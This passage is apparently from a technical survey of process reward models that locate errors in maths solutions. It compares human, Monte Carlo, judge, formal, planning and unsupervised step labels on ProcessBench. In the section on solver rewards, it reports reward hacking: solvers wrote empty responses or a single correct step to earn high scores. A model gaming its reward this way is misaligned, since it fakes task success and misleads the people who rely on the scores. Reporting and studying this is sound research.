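All of these tests reward picking a solution with the right final answer, which is possible without knowing where the others go wrong. ProcessBench later tested directly whether classifiers can locate errors. Training on PRM800K and testing on ProcessBench risks overlap, because Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 MATH test problems into their training data and ProcessBench also draws on that test set. Zheng and colleagues removed the shared problems before training their own classifier. PRM800K is also limited because a single solver wrote all its solutions, so a classifier that uses it is trained on only one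 style of reasoning.

### What human labels cost

Nearly all the effort in training a step classifier on human labels goes into reading the steps to label them. Once the labels exist, training takes little compute. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports training a 14-billion-parameter classifier on PRM800K in about 4.25 hours on eight GPUs.

The most detailed accounts of that expense come from test sets, which need especially reliable labels. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had three to five experts label each solution and discarded about 30% of the solutions. If each discarded solution went through all five experts, the paper's agreement figures imply roughly 19,000 readings for 3,400 usable labels, or between five and six per label.

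Proofs take longer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected labels for 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that frontier models had written to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. The work took 52 annotators more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. A solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 to review on average, and the longest took up to four hours. At that rate, a dataset the size of PRM800K would need about 215,000 hours, which is more than a hundred years of full-time work. (PRM800K surely took far less, since its problems are easier and its labels did not go through three rounds of review.)

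Finding suitable annotators is also difficult, even for grade-school maths. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates on solutions where three of the researchers agreed about the first mistake. Only 21 candidates got at least three out of four right. Four of those 21 later disagreed too often with their colleagues, and removing their work reduced the training data by 21%. Lightman and colleagues required 75% agreement with their own labels on 30 screening questions, then kept mixing hidden test questions into the work and dropped annotators whose quality slipped.

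Numbers like these are a likely reason that much of the later work *LeanPRM* reviews tries to get step labels from cheaper sources, such as final answers.

### How reliable the labels are

After this screening, Uesato and colleagues' annotators agreed on the first wrong step in 92% of the training solutions they had in common. This figure is a little high because the same solutions were also used to screen out unreliable annotators. On solutions with correct final answers, they agreed only 87% of the time on whether the solution contained any error, even though this was an easier question.

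The 87% agreement on solutions with right answers is weaker than it appears. Nearly all of these solutions were sound, so two annotators guessing "sound" most of the time would have agreed on about 80% of them. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.34 for these solutions and 0.915 for the training set.

Uesato and colleagues think that a solution with a wrong final answer usually contains one clear mistake, while mistakes that don't change the answer are subtler. In one of their problems, a boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet its owner rows. The solution says the boat took in 2/10 = 0.2 litres "for every 10 feet", when it should say for every foot. It then calculates 80 × 0.2 as 1.6, but still gives the right final answer, 16. A hurried reader could easily mistake the first error for bad wording. Human labels are therefore least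 reliable for wrong steps in solutions with right answers, which are also the errors that can't be caught by checking the final answer.

#### Different rules for a wrong step

Some disagreements come from the instructions. The four datasets differ in how they define a wrong step and in how they treat the steps that follow the first wrong one.

| Dataset | A step is wrong if it | After the first error |
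|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | is incorrect, or the solver must undo it to succeed | every step counts as wrong |
| PRM800K | is incorrect, unreasonable or hard to verify | no labels |
| ProcessBench | has an error, or a gap that affects validity | no labels |
| Hard2Verify | has an error or lacks sufficient support | steps that build on the error count as wrong |

Gaps in a proof are the hardest for annotators to judge. Proofs often include the claim that a second case "follows by a similar argument". Pandit and colleagues told annotators to accept this only after checking that the first argument carries over, so annotators have to work through the omitted argument themselves. A proof that leaves out a case entirely poses another problem, because no step contains the mistake.

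Trivial formatting can lead annotators to label a solution wrong. One annotator for Uesato and colleagues did so because of a blank step before the final answer, although the researchers considered the solution correct.

What a classifier learns depends on how its training data treats the steps after the first error. If they all count as wrong, as in the data from Uesato and colleagues, the classifier learns to predict whether every step so far is correct. A classifier trained on PRM800K gets no training on steps that follow a mistake, so its scores for those steps mean little. The invented 0.60 for step 3 of the cosine solution would be such a score, so it makes sense that the threshold rule doesn't use it once step 2 has failed.

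#### Where one step ends

A step classifier makes predictions only at the markers, so someone has to decide where to put them. Lightman and colleagues avoided the problem by training their solver to write one step per line. The solutions in ProcessBench come from twelve solvers, some of which break the text after every formula while others write long paragraphs with several deductions in each. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones at logical boundaries. The model changed the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they dropped any solution whose final answer changed.

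Longer steps make an error easier to locate, since there are fewer places to choose from, but the location is less informative. Very short steps may not contain a complete claim to judge. A classifier trained on reasoning divided one way may also perform poorly on reasoning divided another way, so a comparison between detectors should use the same steps.

### One pass over the solution

A step classifier has a fixed amount of computation for each verdict. It reads the solution once, and any checking must happen within the network's layers before it gives a score at a marker. It cannot write down an intermediate result, try a number in a formula or solve the problem by a different route. It also cannot lower an earlier score when a later step exposes a mistake.

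Some of the errors that the large PRM800K classifier missed fit this description. In one solution, the solver claimed that a sequence repeats every 12 terms, when it repeats every 10. A reader would need to write out the terms to be sure. In another, two people exchange coloured balls, and the solver counted five ways to hand back a ball of the same colour because there were five colours. There are ten ways, because in each case the second person has two balls of that colour to choose from. Lightman and colleagues note that the classifier occasionally missed counting mistakes like this. These selected examples illustrate the limit but don't show how often such errors get through, and the classifier did catch many algebra and arithmetic errors.

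Training can greatly improve a model's ability to detect errors. The classifier that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K averaged a balanced F1 of 56.5 on ProcessBench, while its base model, prompted as a judge with a vote over eight runs, averaged 19.9. However, that base model is tuned for solving maths problems and may be unusually bad at following instructions to judge solutions.

Because its computation is fixed, a step classifier also cannot use more time to improve its accuracy, as a reasoning model can by reasoning for longer. Running the classifier again on the same solution gives the same scores.

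In return, the classifier takes very little compute to run. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and a judge writes 8,000 tokens before its verdict (both lengths are invented), the classifier processes 1,000 tokens and the judge 9,000, so with models of equal size the judge does roughly nine times the work. With a vote over eight runs, and the solution read only once, the judge does about 65 times the work. The judge is slower still in practice, because it has to produce its tokens one after another, while the classifier can process the whole solution in parallel. Real judges can write much more, and Pandit and colleagues allowed theirs up to 32,000 tokens per response.

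The classifier's saving in generated tokens matters most when there are many solutions to score. In their main test, Lightman and colleagues scored 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, or 930,000 in total. A judge writing 8,000 tokens about each solution would have generated more than seven billion tokens, while the classifier generated none.

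## Step labels made without human annotators

Because human step labels are expensive, several groups have tried cheaper sources, such as answer keys, formal checking tools and other language models. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are balanced F1 on ProcessBench, averaged over its four problem sets.

### Counting how often a step leads to the right answer

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, they cut a solution off after the step and have a language model, the completer, finish it several times. A program then compares each final answer with the answer key. Estimating a probability from random samples in this way is called Monte Carlo estimation. If k of N continuations reach the correct answer, the step's soft label is k/N. Its hard label is 1 if at least one continuation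 does, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a completer finished the cosine solution eight times from each step, with these invented counts:

| Step | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 | correct |
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | correct |
| 2 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 | first error |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not labelled |

Seven of the eight continuations from step 2 kept using the false formula and answered 28. The eighth included a check showing that cos 208° is negative while cos(−28°) is positive, then backtracked and reached 152. That single recovery gives step 2 a hard label of 1, so the labels put the first error at step 3 instead of step 2.

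Taking more samples makes this worse. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, at least one of eight continuations will succeed with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With 32 continuations, the probability is 97%. The soft label approaches 0.1 instead, but a correct step in a very hard problem may also get 0.1.

Hard problems can also cause correct steps to be labeled as incorrect. If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time from a correct step, there is a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that all eight continuations fail and the step gets a hard label of 0.

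Zheng and colleagues also object that the labels depend heavily on the models that produced them, so they may not generalize to steps written by other models. They add that a continuation can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which was common on olympiad problems in ProcessBench.

Wang, Li and colleagues accept that their definition introduces some noise, but found the labels good enough for choosing between solutions. They labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH training problems, using eight continuations per step, and trained a classifier on the hard labels. For each test problem, the classifier picked one of 256 solutions written by a 67-billion-parameter model. Its choices were correct on 93.3% of GSM8K problems and 47.0% of MATH problems, compared with 88.2% and 45.4% for a majority vote. The classifier did much less well at locating errors. A 7-billion-parameter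 version scored 31.5 on ProcessBench and found the first error in only 14.2% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions.

#### Cost and noise

Monte Carlo labels replace human work with a lot of computation. Labelling every step of a 16-step solution takes 128 continuations at eight per step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier method, OmegaPRM, reduces this number by using binary search to look for only the first error. It tests a step in the middle of a flawed solution, then searches the later half if any continuation from that step reaches the correct answer and the earlier half if none does. Four tests, or 32 continuations, are enough for 16 steps. However, if even one continuation recovers from a wrong step by luck, the search moves to the wrong half.

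*SCAN* (2025) tries to reduce the computation needed for Monte Carlo labels and the noise in them. It corrects the labels using the confidence of the model that generated the data. In a comparison by Jia and colleagues, this raised the score of a classifier built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct from 27.8 to 29.1, and of one built on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 21.8 to 25.9. These gains are modest, perhaps because much of the error in the labels is bias rather than random noise. If a completer reliably recovers from a certain kind of mistake, steps containing that mistake will be labeled correct every time.

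### Adding a second opinion from a judge

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team compared label sources by training the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on four sets of labels. For one set, they used a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge each step.

| Labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
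|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Prompted judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The two middle rows are the most directly comparable because they use the same problems and solutions. Of the two, Monte Carlo labels did better on grade-school problems and far worse on olympiad problems. The human labels gave the best average with the least data, but they cover different solutions, all to MATH problems.

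On OlympiadBench, the classifier trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels accepted only 41.3% of correct solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 97.1%. This gap would be expected if completers often failed from correct steps on hard problems. That can't be the full explanation, though, because the classifier trained on Math-Shepherd data erred in the other direction, accepting 93.8% of correct solutions and locating 7.4% of first errors.

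Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results to Monte Carlo labels measuring the chance of success rather than the correctness of the step. Their other test, in which the classifiers chose the best of eight solutions, fits this explanation. The classifier trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels got 65.9% of final answers right and the one trained on human labels got 64.9%, although the latter did better on ProcessBench. The differences are small, though, and a majority vote got 66.2%, more than any of the classifiers.

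#### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources by keeping a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on where the first error was, a method they call consensus filtering. This left about 40% of the 860,000 samples. Training on these gave much better ProcessBench results than training on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about the same results as training on all the judge's labels. In this experiment, adding Monte Carlo estimates to the judge therefore reduced the training data needed but not the labelling work, since both methods had to label every sample first.

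The choice between hard and soft labels made little difference on the 3 million unfiltered samples, but hard labels did substantially better on the 1.5 million that remained after filtering. Soft labels have the disadvantage of mixing a step's correctness with the problem's difficulty, and Zhang and colleagues think noise in the unfiltered data hid this.

This work produced the team's published 7-billion-parameter classifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores 73.5. The classifier trained on PRM800K from the same base model scores 17 points lower, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2 as a prompted judge with a vote over eight runs. A small specialist can therefore outperform the kind of judge that labels its data, at least if something else removes many of the judge's mistakes.

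### Exact labels from formal tools

A program can give exact step labels if the reasoning is in a formal language. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) presents FoVer, which uses two such programs. For logic problems, FoVer turns each step into a separate inference and uses Z3, an automatic logic solver, to check whether it is valid. For maths, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model turns grade-school word problems into statements for Isabelle, which checks formal proofs.

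*Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) had already applied a similar idea to translating maths into Lean 4, another language for formal proofs. It labels steps by where Lean's compiler reports the first error. For comparison, it also trains a verifier on labels that depend only on whether the whole text compiles.

These labels are exact only for the formal version of a problem. If a model mistranslates a word problem, the tool will correctly check the steps of the wrong problem. The method also can't cover reasoning that nobody knows how to formalise. A proof checker may also use a stricter rule than the test does. For example, *LeanPRM*'s labels count every missing justification as an error.

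#### Planning problems

Planning problems don't need to be translated from English because they are already formal. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) used the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes a situation, the possible actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions that must hold before it can be taken. A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, so Pisano and Navigli treat each action as a reasoning step.

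At each point in a problem, their program tries several random actions, labels them, and writes them out in English from templates. It then takes the best action and repeats the process until it reaches the goal. A planner that is guaranteed to find the shortest plan determines the labels, which have five levels. (The examples are illustrations, not items from the data.)

| Label | Meaning | Example |
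|---|---|---|
| 0 | The action is impossible | Putting a large disc on a smaller one in the Tower of Hanoi |
| 0.25 | The goal becomes unreachable | Pushing a box into a corner where it gets stuck |
| 0.5 | The best plan now has to return to an earlier state | Picking up the wrong block, then having to put it back |
| 0.75 | The action is valid but not part of any shortest plan | Taking a longer route to the goal |
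| 1 | The action belongs to a shortest plan | Taking the shortest route |

Like Monte Carlo labels, most of these levels depend on where a step leads. The planner works this out exactly, whereas a completer's results also reflect its own mistakes. The labels measure progress as well as correctness, so a legal move can get 0.25 even though many checkers of written arguments would accept it.

The dataset has 984,974 steps from 14,714 problems of eleven kinds. Pisano and Navigli added it to existing training data and measured the effect on ProcessBench.

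| Starting point | Without planning data | With planning data |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd data, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 30.4 | 44.0 |
| PRM800K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.9 | 49.3 |
| PRM800K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 60.6 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained further | 73.5 | 73.6 |

Pisano and Navigli suggest that planning data about moving blocks and boxes may help with maths because it trains a classifier to check whether an action's preconditions hold. In the 100 examples they read, the classifiers trained with planning data were better at flagging invalid assumptions and unjustified constraints. But the benefit was large only when the other labels were poor, and it almost disappeared for the strongest classifier. Some of the benefit may also come from having about 800,000 extra training steps, whatever their content.

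The third row starts at 60.6, above the 56.5 from PRM800K in the Qwen study, with the same base model and data. Pisano and Navigli trained their classifier to predict a graded score, which preserved the difference between neutral and positive steps. This change helped more than the planning data did.

The template English sounds little like a model's normal reasoning, so Pisano and Navigli recommend mixing the planning data with other sources instead of using it alone.

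### Learning from final answers alone

Another option is to train a step classifier on outcome labels instead of step labels. The difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which step caused a wrong answer.

An implicit PRM does this with two copies of a language model. One copy, π_ref, stays fixed, while training changes the other, π_θ. The score of a solution with steps s₁ to s_T is a sum of log-ratios, scaled by a constant β:

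$$r = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_t \mid \text{problem and earlier steps})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t \mid \text{problem and earlier steps})}$$

Training raises this sum for solutions with right answers and lowers it for those with wrong ones. Each term then serves as the score of its step. However, the outcome label constrains only the total, so different sets of step scores can give the same loss. If a flawed three-step solution should score −1, the terms could be 0.2, −1.4 and 0.2, which single out the second step, or −0.3, −0.4 and −0.3, which don't clearly single out any step. Jia and colleagues therefore object that implicit PRMs give every step equal credit for the result.

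#### The weakest link

Their alternative uses the prefix labels described earlier, which are 0 up to the first error and 1 from then on. The classifier gives each prefix an error probability p. A solution is flawed if at least one of its prefixes is flawed, so a formula combines these values into one probability that the whole solution is flawed. Training compares that probability with the outcome label.

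The obvious formula is to take the largest p. When Jia and colleagues tried this, the classifier soon gave useful predictions only for the last prefix. That prefix contains the entire solution, so it is enough to predict the outcome, and training has no reason to improve the others. They replaced the maximum with a weighted average in which larger probabilities get larger weights:

$$\hat p = \sum_{t} w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

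The temperature α controls how strongly the average favours large probabilities. As α approaches 0, the formula approaches the maximum, and as α grows it approaches the plain average.

Suppose the classifier is exactly right about the cosine solution, with probabilities 0, 0, 1 and 1. With α = 0.2 the combined probability is 0.993, which almost matches the outcome label of 1. With α = 1 it is only 0.731, so training pushes it higher, which can raise the error probabilities of the first two prefixes even though they contain no error. Training on correct solutions with similar openings lowers those probabilities again.

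Jia and colleagues prove that the true prefix labels are the best solution to this training problem if α is small enough and correct prefixes don't occur too much more often in flawed solutions than in correct ones. The second condition makes sense because if everyone who starts a proof correctly later fails, outcome labels can't distinguish the good start from a mistake. Very hard problems are likely to come close to violating this condition.

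To test the method, a classifier was trained on the Math-Shepherd solutions using only whether each final answer was right, not the Monte Carlo step labels. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the base model, this classifier scored 40.2 and an implicit PRM scored 32.5. Both did better than a classifier trained on the step labels, which scored 27.8.

The method's lead over PQM, its closest competitor, is less certain. PQM, which learns to rank steps using Monte Carlo estimates, averaged 38.1, or 2.1 points lower. Jia and colleagues chose α = 1 because it worked best on the MATH part of ProcessBench, so human step labels influenced one setting. Without the MATH part, the gap shrinks to about 1.0 point, and PQM is ahead on both olympiad sets.

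Another experiment used PRM800K and a different base model, Qwen3-4B. Training on one label per solution nearly matched training on every human step label. But the solution labels came from the step labels, so a solution with a wrong step counted as flawed even if its final answer was right, whereas an answer key would have marked it correct. The result suggests that a classifier trained on reliable labels for whole solutions can learn most of what it needs to locate errors without step labels. Getting reliable solution labels for hard problems still requires somebody to read the working.

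### Voting over repeated checks

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) also did without answer keys in *ScalePRM*. They had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write eight solutions to each of 8,000 maths problems, and Qwen3-32B check every solution 16 times. The majority verdict on each step became its label. From the 16 checks, they then picked one that matched the majority on every step as a training example. The specialist, also built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, learned to give a verdict on each step without an explanation.

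This specialist scored 67.5. With only one check per solution in the training data, the score was 63.9. With one check by a model that could see the correct final answer, it was 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that a checker who knows the answer tends to approve bad steps in solutions that got it right, and to reject good steps in the others. (The 1.1-point difference is small, so the safer conclusion is that voting can replace the answer key, not that it is better.)

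They also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels. The majority verdicts agreed with theirs on 89% of steps, and single checks on 76%. If the 16 checks made independent mistakes and each had a 76% chance of being right on any step, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. The real figure is much lower, so the checks must often make the same mistakes. More votes would not remove these shared mistakes, and the specialist will learn them. Errors in the human labels may also explain some of the disagreement.

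In another run, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote the solutions, labelled them and served as the base for the specialist, which scored 65.1. As a prompted judge on ProcessBench, the same model averaged 52.2 with a vote over eight runs. In this comparison, training on its own majority verdicts added about 13 points, and the trained version no longer had to write out its reasoning. The prompts differed, however, and a better one might have closed part of the gap.

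The vote works less well if it directly rewards the model that writes the solutions. Rahman and colleagues rewarded a solver whenever its answer matched the most common of 16 answers, and after 150 training steps it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. A fixed specialist was more stable. A solver rewarded by a version that explained its verdicts averaged 47.4% accuracy over six sets of maths problems, compared with 43.9% for one rewarded using an answer key.

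### Training without any labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses the probabilities that a general model assigns to two marks, "+" for a correct step and "−" for a wrong one, instead of asking for written verdicts.

To score the proposal that a solution's first error is at step j, the method inserts a "+" after each earlier step and a "−" after step j, then adds the logarithms of the model's probabilities for those marks. If the proposal is that there is no error, every step gets a "+". For a single solution, this is the same formula as log P(j) for a step classifier, but the probabilities come from a model not trained for the task.

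The important addition is to score many solutions together. The method joins N marked solutions into one long text and averages their scores:

$$S(j_1,\dots,j_N)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{t<j_n}\log p^{+}_{n,t}+\mathbb 1[j_n\le T_n]\,\log p^{-}_{n,j_n}\Big)$$

Here T_n is the number of steps in solution n, and the factor in front of the last logarithm is 1 if the proposal includes an error and 0 if it doesn't. The model has all earlier solutions and their marks in its context when it predicts the next mark, so sensible marks on early solutions act as examples and make sensible marks on later ones more probable.

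Bad marks can also score highly if they follow a simple pattern, such as marking every solution as error-free or always marking the first step as wrong. A penalty discourages these patterns once they account for more than about three quarters of a batch, with longer solutions counting slightly more. This assumes that a batch won't consist almost entirely of correct solutions, because marking such a batch correctly would also incur the penalty.

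A step classifier built on the same model then learns to propose error positions that score well. Its training objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb E\Big[S(j_1,\dots,j_N)+\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tau_n)\big)\Big]$$

where S now includes the penalty, the positions are random draws from the classifier's own predictions, and H is the entropy of those predictions for solution τ_n. Entropy is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many positions, so the second term keeps it from becoming certain too early. With γ = 1 it became almost certain within 400 training steps, and with γ = 9 it stayed close to guessing evenly. The experiments use γ = 3. Once trained, the classifier reads one solution at a time, like any other.

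#### A stronger opponent

Training used the PRM800K solutions without their labels. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was the base model and also computed the joint score. The classifier clearly beat a judge built on the same model. But that judge was told not to explain its answer, so it had no chance to reason, and its verdict was the error position with the highest score for that one solution. Zheng and colleagues had tested the same model with a prompt that let it write out its checks, which is a tougher comparison.

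| Detector, all from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without written reasoning | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| Unsupervised classifier | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |
| Judge with written reasoning, single answer | 63.3 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 39.4 |
| Judge with written reasoning, vote over eight | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 |

With a vote over eight runs, the reasoning judge scores higher than the classifier on all four sets, by 11 points on GSM8K and by 0.7 to 2.3 points on the others. With a single answer, it scores higher on three sets and 0.4 points lower on Omni-MATH. The classifier's advantage therefore depends on the judge not writing out its reasoning. Training gave the classifier most of the benefit of written reasoning in a single pass over the solution.

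Rahman and colleagues trained a specialist from the same model, using the model's own votes as labels. It averaged 65.1, compared with about 48.4 for the unsupervised classifier. Neither used human labels or answer keys. Their training problems and output formats differ, but much of the gap is probably because the specialist learned from written checks and the classifier from immediate judgments.

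#### As a reward for a solver

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports a more favourable result from reinforcement learning, in which a solver generates solutions and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The small solver Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on three sets of maths problems when its only reward came from the unsupervised classifier, compared with 43.2% when the reward came from an answer key.

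A classifier with the same design but trained on PRM800K's human labels was easier to exploit. Solvers learned to write empty or meaningless responses that it scored highly, in one case within 50 training iterations. The unsupervised classifier didn't entirely prevent this kind of failure, which is called reward hacking. One solver, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to write a single correct step and stop. Asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, it split the equation into its two cases, gave no answer, and received a reward of 0.99. A detector of wrong steps is unlikely to reject this response because it contains no error.

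The same paper tested whether the labels or the training method made the difference by using ordinary supervised training to fit another classifier to the unsupervised classifier's labels. The solver did not return to giving empty responses, although it wrote its whole solution as one long step. The labels therefore seem to matter more than the training method. Human labels gave the less robust reward here, even though they had produced the best error detector in the Qwen study.

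### The label sources side by side

The scores below come from different base models and training sets, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable. "7B" stands for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and "14B" for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Label source | Human input | Known bias | Average balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimates (Zhang and colleagues) | Answer keys | Approves errors that the completer can repair, rejects sound steps in hard problems | 40.1 (7B) |
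| Prompted judge (Zhang and colleagues) | None for the labels | Repeats the judge's mistakes | 46.5 (7B) |
| Agreement of the two (Zhang and colleagues) | Answer keys | Drops solutions on which the sources disagree | 73.5 (7B, published model) |
| Planning problems (Pisano and Navigli) | Problem rules and English templates | Measures progress as well as correctness, in unnatural language | 44.0 (7B, with Math-Shepherd data) |
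| Final answers, implicit PRM (Jia and colleagues) | Answer keys | Spreads credit over all steps | 32.5 (7B) |
| Final answers, weakest link (Jia and colleagues) | Answer keys, and human step labels to tune one setting | Treats right answers with wrong steps as sound | 40.2 (7B) |
| Vote over 16 checks (Rahman and colleagues) | None for the labels | Keeps mistakes that most checks share | 67.5 (14B) |
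| Joint score (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*) | None for the labels | Favours simple patterns of marks, and relies on judgments without written reasoning | 48.4 (14B) |

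## Training verifiers that write out their checks

A reasoning verifier is trained like a step classifier, but it writes out a check of each step before giving a verdict, as a prompted judge does. One version of *ScalePRM* worked this way. Choosing between trained and prompted models is therefore no longer a choice between a fast score and slower written reasoning, and a comparison has to separate the effect of training from the effect of written reasoning.

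Having people write thousands of detailed checks would cost even more than having them provide labels. The usual solution is to let a model write the checks and use labels to pick out the good ones.

### Fine-tuning on filtered checks

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, used this approach to build a verifier called ThinkPRM.

1. They gave QwQ-32B-Preview problems and solutions from PRM800K, some of them incomplete. It critiqued each step, marked it correct or incorrect, and stopped at the first incorrect one. They sampled four such checks per solution.
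2. A program kept a check only if it had a readable verdict for every step, all the verdicts matched the human labels, and it was at most 4,096 tokens long. Sampling stopped at 1,000 checks, with roughly equal numbers for right and wrong final answers.
3. They fine-tuned several reasoning models on these 1,000 checks. For a model with 14 billion parameters, this took an hour and a half on one GPU.

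The 1,000 checks cover about 8,000 step labels, or roughly 1% of the 712,000 in the PRM800K training data. (The program also needed labels to reject bad checks, so it probably used more than 8,000 in total.)

Khalifa and colleagues score a whole solution by adding the question "Is the solution correct?" after the written check. The score is the model's probability of "yes" divided by the sum of its probabilities of "yes" and "no".

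#### The same model, prompted and trained

Three of the base models were R1-Distill-Qwen models, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen models on reasoning from its larger R1 model. The fourth was QwQ-32B-Preview itself. The table shows F1 scores on the OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH parts of ProcessBench, in that order. The first prompt asks only whether the solution is correct, and the second asks for the first wrong step and then a yes or no.

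| Base model | Prompted, yes or no | Prompted, first wrong step | Trained (ThinkPRM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 / 5.4 | – | 76.3 / 75.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 / 45.7 | – | 73.4 / 74.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 / 67.8 | 77.7 / 76.6 | 87.3 / 85.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 / 55.5 | 65.4 / 69.0 | 73.1 / 73.2 |

These scores are for verdicts on whole solutions, so they are not comparable with ProcessBench scores for locating the error. The F1 formula also seems to differ, because random guessing scores 39.1 and 32.7 here, while a coin toss between yes and no would give a balanced F1 of 50.

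Part of the gain comes from giving usable verdicts more often. When prompted, the smallest model failed to give one more than half the time. Common problems were endless loops, running out of tokens, and solving the problem instead of checking the solution. Training cut these failures to about 2%. But this can't explain the gain for QwQ-32B-Preview on OlympiadBench, where its score rose by 22.5 points even though its share of unusable outputs rose from 7.9% to 15.1%.

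For the two largest models, the second prompt also produced between a third and three quarters of the improvement that training did, without any training. The trained models still scored higher, by 9 to 10 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 4 to 8 for QwQ-32B-Preview. These smaller differences are a better estimate of what the models learned from the 1,000 checks.

Khalifa and colleagues also compared the trained and prompted 14-billion-parameter models on 200 problems from Omni-MATH, giving both the same number of tokens. They made the models re-examine their verdicts by inserting phrases such as "Let's verify again". ThinkPRM, the trained model, scored 7.2 points higher. The prompted model got worse beyond 16,000 tokens.

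#### Against a step classifier

The step classifier in this study used the same base model as ThinkPRM and was trained on all 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench with about a hundredth of the labels, and 15 points higher on the 200 problems when it had extra time to recheck. ThinkPRM used more computation in both cases, because it typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, while the classifier reads the solution once. The result shows that written reasoning can replace a large number of labels, but each verdict takes more computation.

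ThinkPRM also has weaknesses that come from writing its checks in order. After rejecting a step, it is more likely to reject later ones. Its scores also cluster near 0 and 1, which makes them less useful for ranking solutions it considers correct. GPT-4o's scores similarly became less spread out when it explained them first.

### Checks that run code

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, followed a similar recipe without human step labels. They started from Monte Carlo estimates, but labelled each step by how much it changed the chance of success:

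$$P_t = \frac{\text{success rate after step } t}{\text{success rate before step } t}$$

A step counts as correct if this ratio is at least 0.8. With the invented counts for the cosine solution, the ratio is 6/7 (0.86) for step 1 and 1/6 (0.17) for step 2. So the rule places the first error at step 2, as the experts did, while the hard labels place it at step 3.

QwQ-32B then wrote an analysis of each step and Python code to test it. A program ran the code and added the output to the text before the model gave its verdict. Zhao and colleagues kept a solution only if the verdicts matched the labels on every step. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples, which they used to fine-tune R1-Distill models.

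One of their examples shows why running code can help. A solution replaced cos 86° with sin 2°, although the correct value is sin 4°. The verifier's written analysis accepted this because it treated 86 as 90 − 2. The verifier's code then compared cos 86° with sin 2° and printed "False", and the verifier went back to the step.

To measure the effect of reasoning, Zhao and colleagues trained another copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on the same data to answer yes or no immediately. It averaged a balanced F1 of 60.0 on ProcessBench, and the full verifier averaged 75.2. Since both had the same labels, this 15-point gain comes from the written checks and the code. (The base model was built to reason at length, so the version without reasoning may have had an unusually hard task.)

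A vote over eight runs raised the full verifier's score to 80.5. A verifier trained on written analysis without code scored 78.8 with the same vote, so code added less than 2 points. One trained on code without analysis scored only 69.6.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

ThinkPRM and GenPRM learn by imitating a fixed collection of checks. In reinforcement learning, the verifier writes new checks throughout training and gets a reward when its verdict agrees with the label. It can therefore discover ways of checking that are not in any collection.

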